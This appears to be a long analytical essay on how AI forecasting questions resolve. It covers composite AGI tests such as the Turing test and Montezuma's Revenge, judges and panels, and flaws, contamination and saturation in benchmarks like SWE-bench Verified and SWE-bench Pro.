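A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 because the answers seemed to require common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge (Abstract Reprint)* that several systems built on language models had beaten it by 2019. This part of the Metaculus question was therefore already close to obsolete when the question opened in January 2020.

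The SAT part requires a score equivalent to 600 in 2016, which is no obstacle for a model that can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. The difficulty is the limit on training data, because developers train models on much of the public web, which contains many SAT exams, and seldom publish a full list of what they used. The limit was a sensible precaution against memorized answers in 2020, but it could now disqualify a system that obviously doesn't need to memorize them.

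*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps in a pyramid. Finishing the first level requires visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), so an AI system can finish the level and still fail Metaculus's test. GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that's better at Montezuma's Revenge than humans* describes an early program that usually found 22 rooms and occasionally all 24.

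The time limit is harder to meet. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore, a program designed to explore games, reached the last room in 62% of runs. The median successful run took 42 million frames, or about 194 hours of play at 60 frames a second, which is nearly twice the limit. Go-Explore also can't take an SAT or hold a conversation, so it wouldn't count as unified even if it were faster.

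Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, considered the Atari game the only part of the test left to pass. That seems too generous, given the limit on SAT exams and the requirements of the Turing test.

### What it takes to pass a Turing test

In a Turing test, judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversing with both. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the traditional format of the Loebner final, which had four judges, four programs and four humans. In each of four rounds, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one human by text. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

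Even a perfect imitator could lose under these rules. If judges can't tell the program from the human and have to guess, the program has a 50% chance of fooling each judge. It then has a 69% chance (11/16) of fooling at least two out of four, and a 32% chance of doing so in three contests in a row. Metaculus requires a system to pass "reliably", which a strict resolver could interpret so that no system could pass, even one that judges can't tell from a human.

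*On the Loebner Silver Prize* considers this the hardest of the four parts because only this one is adversarial. Judges who find a weakness can keep asking about it. The system also has to hide some abilities that few people have, such as recalling the exact population of Norway. A judge can expose most commercial chatbots by asking how to make a chemical weapon, because they refuse in a recognizable way. A developer would probably have to build a special version to pass, and might earn little from it.

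In 2026 researchers tested a model in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 games the judges' final verdicts were correct 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model met the passing standard the researchers had set in advance. The result would be debatable under a rule that the model must fool half the judges, because 44% of the verdicts were wrong but 53% were either wrong or undecided.

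Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, tried to fix some of these problems in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the AI converses with judges for at least two hours. "Informed" means that the judges and human participants have expert knowledge of AI systems and how they fail. "Adversarial" means that both groups do their best to make the AI lose. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

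Barnett's conversations are harder than the Loebner Prize's, but his scoring is fairer. With five human participants, the AI needs only half the judges to rank it above at least one of them. Each judge would have a one-in-six chance of ranking a perfect imitator last, so with four judges it would pass about 98% of the time.

In October 2025, the median forecast was that an AI would pass Barnett's test in May 2029, which implies a little over a 50% chance before 2030. At the time, forecasters gave an 85% chance on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question about a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap also suggests that forecasters don't treat "passing the Turing test" as one event.

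Someone also has to organize such a test. Manifold's *AGI When?* refers traders to Barnett's criteria, and some traders have noted that published Turing tests last about five minutes. A test that needs several AI experts to spend two hours on each conversation is much more expensive.

### The stricter version

Metaculus has another question about the first "general" AI system, without the word "weakly", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio. It must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari race car. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, it needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It also has to solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS on the first try.

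The two benchmarks look like the easiest parts of the test for current models, but someone still has to publish the scores. AGI Society's list of headline results for GPT-6 Astra includes neither score. The rule about every MMLU subject is also stricter than it looks, because errors in the official answer key for one subject could lower the score of a system that answers correctly.

Whether the model car belongs in the test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Some people think a general AI should be able to do manual work. But an AI that could do all office work and couldn't assemble the car would transform the economy without resolving the forecasting question.

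In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weak version and November 2030 for the strict one.

### Waiting for the last part

A composite test resolves YES only once the system has met every condition. If each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date and they are independent, the chance that all four are met is 41% (0.8⁴). If the same advances in AI would help meet all four, the chance could be as high as 80%. People who judge the question by their general sense of AI progress will tend to answer near 80%.

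The remaining conditions in the Metaculus questions are more independent than they first seem, because they depend partly on whether anyone chooses to run a long Turing test, teach a general model an old video game, or disclose the model's training data. Faster progress in mathematics or programming doesn't make any of these much more likely.

The history of the forecast fits this explanation. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median date for weakly general AI was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042. About a year after that, it had moved up to January 2026. By October 2025 it had moved back almost two years, to October 2027, according to the question's page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), even though AI had improved enormously since forecasters settled on January 2026. They may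 have started to read the conditions more carefully.

A delay in meeting the composite test also affects questions that depend on it. On Metaculus, for example, forecasters estimate the number of months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and their median in 2026 was 28.1. If nobody tests an AI on the Atari game until two years after the other conditions are met, that gap shrinks by 24 months even though superintelligent AI arrives no sooner.

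A composite test doesn't have to require every part, so a single irrelevant or neglected task need not prevent it from being met. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose ten tasks and a threshold of eight for their bet on AI's abilities at the end of 2027. If AI has an independent 80% chance of completing each task, it has an 11% chance of completing all ten and a 68% chance of completing at least eight.

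Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will pay only $2,000. If Brundage cares equally about every dollar, the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. The weakness is that some tasks, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, have no obvious pass mark, so a panel of judges decides which tasks AI has accomplished.

### Contests that stopped

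Outside contests are an attractive source of forecasting questions because the organizers supply the test, the judges and a date, but forecasters then depend on the organizers' money and enthusiasm.

The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019, in a new format without judges. In 2021, Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus annulled the question about a month after opening it, labelling it "Ambiguous".

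The Winograd contest lapsed too. Commonsense Reasoning, the group behind it, says the software company Nuance stopped sponsoring it and no longer offers the $25,000 prize. Metaculus had two questions about later rounds, and both resolved as ambiguous. *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* had 72 forecasters, who gave a 33% chance of significant progress. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema* (Anthony, 2018) had 77 forecasters and a median forecast of 88.7.

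The second annulment is more frustrating. AI systems passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, so a forecast of 88.7 was probably close to what a contest would have found. Those 77 people judged the pace of improvement well but got no credit because nobody held the contest.

An annulled question can also hide an error. Metaculus annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, a question about making forecasts on Metaculus, for which the median date was August 2032. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing two comparisons, one of them a Metaculus tournament. The forecasters seem to have been about six years too late, but they lost no points because the question was annulled.

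### Famous feats

A simpler way to avoid benchmarks is to name a feat so impressive that everyone will notice it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of them, was proved with AI in November 2026.

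Feats like this have advantages. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so no developer could find a proof in its training data. Nobody has to design a test, and the problem won't become easier or go out of date before the deadline. The Olympiad gold medal that forecasters thought so unlikely had some of these advantages.

But a feat gives little warning. Forecasters should update when a benchmark score rises from 40% one year to 70% the next, but an unsolved problem has no intermediate score for them to track. A feat is also narrow evidence. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics but weak evidence that AI can run a shop.

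The phrase "substantially assist" leaves a lot to the resolver's judgment. A mathematician might use AI to find an old paper, check a calculation, prove one lemma out of 30, or suggest the central idea. Most people would say that suggesting the central idea counts and finding an old paper doesn't. For the cases in between, a resolver could consider how much of the proof AI wrote, or whether people would have found the proof without it. These standards can give different answers, because an AI might contribute one sentence that solves the problem, or write 200 pages that any graduate student could have written.

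Another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, shows how this could matter. According to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proof in September 2026 that came from an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. LEAP's question is about AI in general, so Astra's role doesn't affect the answer. But if the question had been whether a publicly available model would substantially assist with a Millennium Prize problem, the answer would depend on whether formalizing and checking a proof counts as substantial assistance.

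Whether the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the Millennium Prize would be a clearer criterion, but a slow one. The institute waits at least two years after a solution is published, so a question about the award could not resolve YES for the Riemann hypothesis before late 2028.

Even a forecast about journal publication can be hard to judge. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In August, after AI had proved dozens of theorems, she decided that her prediction had clearly failed. But she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that when she looked more closely, the outcome was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

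### Asking people to decide

Human judges can handle situations the question writer didn't foresee. They can ignore an irrelevant Atari game, notice that a model has memorized the answers, and give credit for an ability nobody thought to test in 2020. For a target like "AI that can do most of what people can do", a sensible person who has used the system for a month may well know more than you could learn from any list of scores.

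The simplest version uses one judge. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience. It is easy to check whether he has made that statement about AGI, and he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone.

However, forecasters have to predict what Bostrom will say as well as how AI will develop. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance by 2050, and thinks that if it exists, there is a 70% chance Bostrom will have said so by then. Ignoring the chance that he says so too early, they should give a 42% chance that he will have declared AGI by 2050. He might not declare it if he adopts a stricter definition as AI improves, or decides that the term has become useless. He was born in 1973, so forecasts for late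 in the century also depend on whether he lives to be very old and still gives opinions.

The answer can depend on who judges. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition. If the tournament had named Brockman as judge instead of Bostrom, the question would arguably have resolved YES that month.

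Some forecasters predict such statements directly. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that one or more AI companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. It is easier to check whether a company has made that claim than whether AGI exists, but it can still be unclear. Brockman helps run OpenAI but said he was speaking personally, so his remark may not count as a claim by the company.

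### Panels

A panel's verdict depends less on any one person's definition or mood. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if two of them always follow the third, the panel is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

If people disagree about whether a system passes Metaculus's composite test for weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts vote, and the author chooses the experts. He therefore needs only one of them to agree with him. The rules say he must choose them in good faith, and there is no reason to think he wouldn't, but people tend to respect experts who share their views.

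Vaguely defined panels are worse. Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve YES if "industry experts" agreed it had happened, but the rule didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree. One trader refused to bet because industry experts are biased.

LEAP's organizers used a large panel with known members. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, then asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios, which are a different quantity.

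Two experts could both answer 25% for the rapid scenario for different reasons. The first is sure that AI progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, so she gives the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the panel's most common choice. The second thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 75% chance that nobody does. Only the second expert's answer can be read as a probability. The published average mixes the two kinds of answer, and no later calculation can separate them.

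The design is still useful because it gives a clear number in 2030 even if the experts disagree, and they don't have to agree on what "rapid" means. But it measures their opinions about progress. If their standards rise as people get used to AI, progress that would have seemed rapid to them in 2025 may seem moderate in 2030.

### Judges with something at stake

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that AI image generators would be able to handle complicated descriptions within three years. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, an AI got every detail right in at least one of ten tries.

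Three months later he announced that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Many readers thought several of the pictures were wrong, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 a newer OpenAI model drew the scenes well enough for him to win the bet.

Alexander had written unusually precise rules, but he still judged his own bet too generously at first. He was honest enough to back down when readers corrected him, which they could do because he had published the pictures. Strict rules have drawbacks too, and he now complains that prediction platforms are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". A flexible judge can ignore a technicality that defeats the point of a question, but can also use that freedom to favor his own side, as Alexander did when he had $100 at stake and accepted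 a robot in place of a woman.

AI companies have far more at stake. Forecasters use their safety assessments because the companies know things about their models that nobody else does. But a company that controls both the rating and the scale can make a question impossible to settle for reasons of its own. OpenAI left a survey question without an answer when it dropped its persuasion rating, though nothing suggests that it did this to affect a forecast.

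A company rating its own model has reasons to err in either direction. A high rating may require expensive safeguards or attract regulators, but it may also impress investors. So an outsider can't simply assume that companies understate their models' abilities and correct for it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the company's own progress, and either an observed or an expected speed-up meets it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected speed-ups is sensible in a safety policy, since precautions are more useful before the danger arrives, but it is awkward for settling forecasts. A question on whether Anthropic would announce in 2026 that it had met the threshold resolves YES, even though the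 evidence behind the announcement is partly another forecast.

Outside evaluators can check some of this. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. That is a good reason to have someone other than the company as judge. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so forecasters have to trust METR's judgment.

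## Whether a score keeps its meaning once developers aim at it

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems behind one of the 2025 survey's questions, is the best-documented case of a test that nearly every AI developer tried to do well on. It came out in August 2024 and soon became the standard measure of how well AI can program. Eighteen months after its release, OpenAI, which had helped create it, told other developers to stop using it.

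### How the test works

Each problem is a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Somebody has already fixed it, and the human-written solution, called the gold patch, came with a set of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model gets the text of the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code. The grading software then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed on the old code and are run again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

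Tests grade the model's answer automatically, so grading takes little work and is repeatable. But the score depends on tests that programmers originally wrote to check one particular fix.

Many of the tests in the original SWE-bench of 2023 were unfair. For example, to pass one problem about a setting that a function ignored, a model had to display a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion it had no access to. OpenAI therefore asked 93 developers to review 1,699 problems, with three developers on each, and dropped any problem in which any of the three saw a serious flaw. That removed 68.3% of the problems, and OpenAI picked the final 500 from the rest. Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

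OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems and their solutions, because both were public.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts at each. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

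In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One problem concerned a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The people who fixed it wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests look for it by name. The problem description never mentions that name, so a model that fixed the tool with a differently named function failed before the tests could run.

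In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One of these problems came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs in a function. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The last seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

The audit also found contamination, which means test questions or answers were in a model's training data. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

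Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the test. The record rose 6 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so memory of this kind could in principle account for the whole rise. OpenAI didn't show that it did, and earlier models may have solved some of the same 31 problems.

To see how common contamination was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies. It gave GPT-5 the answers and 15 turns per problem to draw out what the other model had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from its ID alone.

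GPT-5 could have accidentally revealed the answers, but OpenAI used another model to check for that and had people review the clearest cases. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI published examples without saying how many of the 500 problems each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix when prompted for it may also be able to solve the problem without relying on memory.

### How high an honest score could go

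Suppose a model solves every problem correctly but knows nothing about the tests. If it fails all 82 flawed problems, it scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey predicted 88%, or 440 problems. If OpenAI's count is right and the tests for the flawed problems reject all correct work, a model could reach 88% only by passing at least 22 of those tests.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate implied a higher ceiling. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%, so an honest model could reach 90% or more. They found 85 problems that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. At that rate, the invalid problems among all 85 would make up about 6% of the test. Including problems that only one or two of the systems had solved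 raised the estimate to 10%.

The two estimates are closer than they look. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 problems were flawed, that would be about 48 problems, or just under 10% of the test. So the disagreement is mostly about what share of the hard problems is unfair. One reason to prefer OpenAI's figure is that it had more people look at more problems, but whether a problem is unfair is a matter of judgment. A programmer who knows a project's conventions might guess a function name that looks arbitrary to an outsider.

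Before the audit, Epoch AI had doubted that flawed problems explained why scores stopped near 80%. Between them, the models in its own runs had solved 87% of the problems. That would be good evidence against a ceiling of 84% if the models had solved them all without relying on memorized fixes, but a model that has memorized the fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution.

Scores soon passed both ceilings. Anthropic reported 93.9% for its Mythos Preview model in spring 2026, and 95.5% for Mythos 5 in its June report. The testing company Vals AI ran the benchmark itself, and the top score in its *SWE-bench Verified* on September 1 was 97.0%, by Claude Opus 5. The right-hand column shows the fewest of the 82 flawed problems each system could have passed, assuming it solved all the others.

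| System | Score | Fewest flawed problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| Best result counted in the 2025 survey | 80.9% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | About 50 |
| Mythos 5 | 95.5% | About 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 |

Either the models remembered many of the answers, or they had become good at guessing what a project's programmers would want, or many of the flawed problems were never impossible. To investigate the first possibility, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every answer with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the answer came from memory. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious problems.

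Mythos Preview scored 13.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, and it still led by at least 9.6 points after a filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems. This is fairly strong evidence that the model had improved, but weaker evidence about the 93.9% score itself, because a model can remember a function's name without copying enough of the fix for anyone to notice. Anthropic also says its data are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems.

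A score near the top of a test is very hard to interpret when the test's ceiling is unknown. In a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a reader converted scores on this test into time horizons. By that conversion, an increase from 80.8% to 93.9% raised the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The reader had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

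### The recommended replacement

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer problems, 731 of them public. None of the models OpenAI tested could reproduce a complete gold patch from that benchmark from memory. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong and reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems.

The most common flaw it found was that tests were too lenient. One problem was to add a way to register on a website without an email address, but the tests always supplied one, so they never checked the new feature. Another problem's tests failed correct solutions because the benchmark had kept the tests from an early version of the project, which wrongly treated "is not one of" as "is one of".

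In May the company Datacurve examined 30 problems from SWE-bench Pro, using an AI judge to decide whether each solution worked. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the official tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve had a reason to look for faults, because it was promoting its own test, DeepSWE, for which it reported much lower error rates.

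OpenAI later reached a similar conclusion. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 problems to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI put the share of broken problems at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

For about 69 of the engineers' 249 problems, the main fault was that the tests were too lenient, which raises scores. The other 180 or so mostly penalize correct work. A model that solved every problem but was marked wrong on those 180 would score 75%. By Datacurve's figures, 24% of correct solutions fail, so a perfect model would score 76%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, above both of those limits.

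A software project keeps a record of every change, and in some copies of SWE-bench Pro that record included the fix the model was supposed to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the test in June because some models had copied the solution from that record. This is easy to prevent. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the company deletes the later history and cuts off internet access when it runs that benchmark.

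### Trying many versions and publishing one

A developer can also raise a score even when the problems have no flaws. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some developers privately test many versions of a model and publish only the one they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

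Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random error in the votes typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest-rated version will then look about 20 points better than it is, on average. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The inflation goes away if the site keeps collecting votes after the release and stops counting the earlier ones. LMArena also said in its reply to the study that any developer was free to submit more models.

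New votes don't help if the developer has tailored a version to the voters. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the site. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later came 32nd. The rating was probably a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental model, but it was a bad guide to the model people could get. If forecasters write a question about "Llama 4" without specifying the version, it's unclear which of the two counts.

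### Scaffolds, time limits and missing results

In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 got 82.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold that the company uses for most models, and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. The gap can be much larger. Brand and Denain got 33% from a version of DeepSeek's R1 model, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% for it using a different scaffold. SWE-bench has a separate ranking for comparing language models directly, because its main leaderboard includes everything from a simple loop to a system that makes several attempts and reviews them.

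When Epoch AI replaced its scaffold in February 2026 and raised the limits on how much text a model could process, scores rose significantly. Someone who had bet on Epoch AI's figure for an existing model could have won because of the upgrade. Epoch AI also notes that developers haven't always run the whole test. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

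Mythos Preview scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. When Anthropic reran the test with corrected problems and about four times as much time, the model scored 92.1%. GPT-5.4 gained only 7 points from the same changes. Anthropic had a sensible reason for allowing more time, since a strict time limit partly measures how fast the company's computers are. But a forecasting question about whether the model would reach 90% could resolve either way depending on which run was used, and the developer could choose which run to publicize.

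A developer with access to a test's problems can benefit even if it never trains on the answers, because it can use the problems to decide which version of a model to release. OpenAI has access to most of FrontierMath's hardest problems, though its models haven't done better on those than on the hardest problems it doesn't have.

Developers also decide which results to publish. Anthropic left out Mythos Preview's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, because many of the images had turned up in the training data. That was an honest reason, and publishing a score it didn't trust would have been worse. But forecasters can't always tell an honest omission from an attempt to hide a bad result, and a question that relies on developers' announcements goes unanswered in either case.

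### Scores that developers lower

Most of these methods raise scores, but a developer may also want a lower one. Suppose a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to make the model harder to misuse, and its score on a hacking test falls from 92% to 80%.

A question on whether the model will reach 90% on that test then resolves NO, even though the company knows how to make a model that would. That NO is a false negative for a forecaster who wants to know how good AI has become at hacking, but it is the right answer for one who is worried about what criminals can do with the released model.

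Safeguards can have the same effect after training. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model if they look dangerous. This happened in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 84.3%. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and Anthropic says the safeguards are why Fable 5 is slightly behind on some tests. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 result for ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding a program without seeing its code, because the safeguards block that kind of task.

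### Betting on a leaderboard

In prediction markets, these details can affect who gets paid. Polymarket, where people bet real money, has run monthly markets on which company has the best AI model, and they pay out based on LMArena's ratings at a fixed time. Using a ranking is appealing because it gives the vague word "best" a definite meaning.

Which model ranks first can depend on small differences. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 was ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. If each problem were an independent trial, chance would typically move a score of 97% by about 0.8 points, so a second run could easily reverse the order. In a market on which model will rank first, employees who know which models their company is about to enter also have an advantage over everyone else.

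How a leaderboard adds up results can decide which model ranks first. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two scores for each model. GPT-5.5 solves more of the problems, 56.8% to Fable 5's 46.5%, but Fable 5 leads by 29.1% to 15.9% when the code must also be in good taste.

The organization that runs a leaderboard can also change the tests behind it. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 65 points to 76 and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The change improved the index, but anyone who had bet in May that Opus 4.8 would stay ahead through June would have lost because of it, even if they had read the rules carefully.

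### Evidence that the skills are real

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that aiming at a test often improves the skill it measures. A model trained on thousands of real bug fixes will probably learn to fix bugs. Brand and Denain knew that contamination was likely but still thought top scores on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by themselves.

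A new model's gains on one test mostly carry over to others, which suggests that developers are doing more than learning the test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports the largest jump between consecutive major releases that the company had recorded on its programming test. The table compares Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 on that test and four others. The last row is from legal tasks that the legal AI company Harvey keeps private.

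| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95% |
| APEX-SWE | 45.3% | 65.5% |
| FrontierCode (hardest problems) | 13.4% | 29.3% |
| Senior SWE-Bench (working code in good taste) | 25.0% | 29.1% |
| Harvey's private legal tasks | 10.4% | 13.3% |

Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public legal tasks, slightly less than on the private ones, so making the tasks public doesn't seem to have raised its score.

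Problems that didn't exist when developers collected the training data are better still. The USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026 took place after Mythos Preview's training cutoff, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Google's Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 coding problems are original, and nobody has added the solutions to the public projects they concern. People wrote its grading programs by hand to check what the code does, which should avoid most of the trouble with narrow tests.

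Contamination doesn't always raise scores much, either. Anthropic found that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, were in its training data. It then changed 100 of the questions to make the old answers wrong while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals, and so did the Google and OpenAI models Anthropic tried. If the models had been relying on memory, they should have done worse.

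Independent runs can show whether a developer has exaggerated a score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using its Codex scaffold. With a different scaffold, the group that maintains the leaderboard measured 81%, and Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, measured 83%. These close results suggest that the score didn't depend on who ran the test. Rerunning a test can't detect contamination, however, because a model trained on the answers would have the same advantage in every run.

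*How good is Mythos?* allows a rough estimate of how much a popular benchmark can overstate a model's ability. It finds that Mythos Preview is a month or two ahead of the trend in AI progress on many good benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, possibly because of memorization. If memorization explains the whole difference, it inflates the SWE-bench Pro result by one or two months of progress. An error of that size would rarely change the answer to whether AI will reach some level within five years, but it could easily decide a prediction market on which company is ahead at the end of June.

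## Whether tests last until forecasts come due

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI kept in the test. A better model could solve only one more, and after that the test could not measure further progress. A forecast made in late 2026 of the 2030 record can therefore predict only whether a model will have solved all 41 problems by then.

A test is saturated when it no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. This can happen without cheating, if models get good at what the test measures. Forecasts about AI often have deadlines five or ten years away, so a test that saturates in two years is of little use for settling them.

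### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically too close to tell apart and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are close together but low, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, since two models can both beat people and still differ from each other.

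Their saturation index starts from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅. It compares that gap with its standard error (SE), which is how far chance would typically move it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which requires a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

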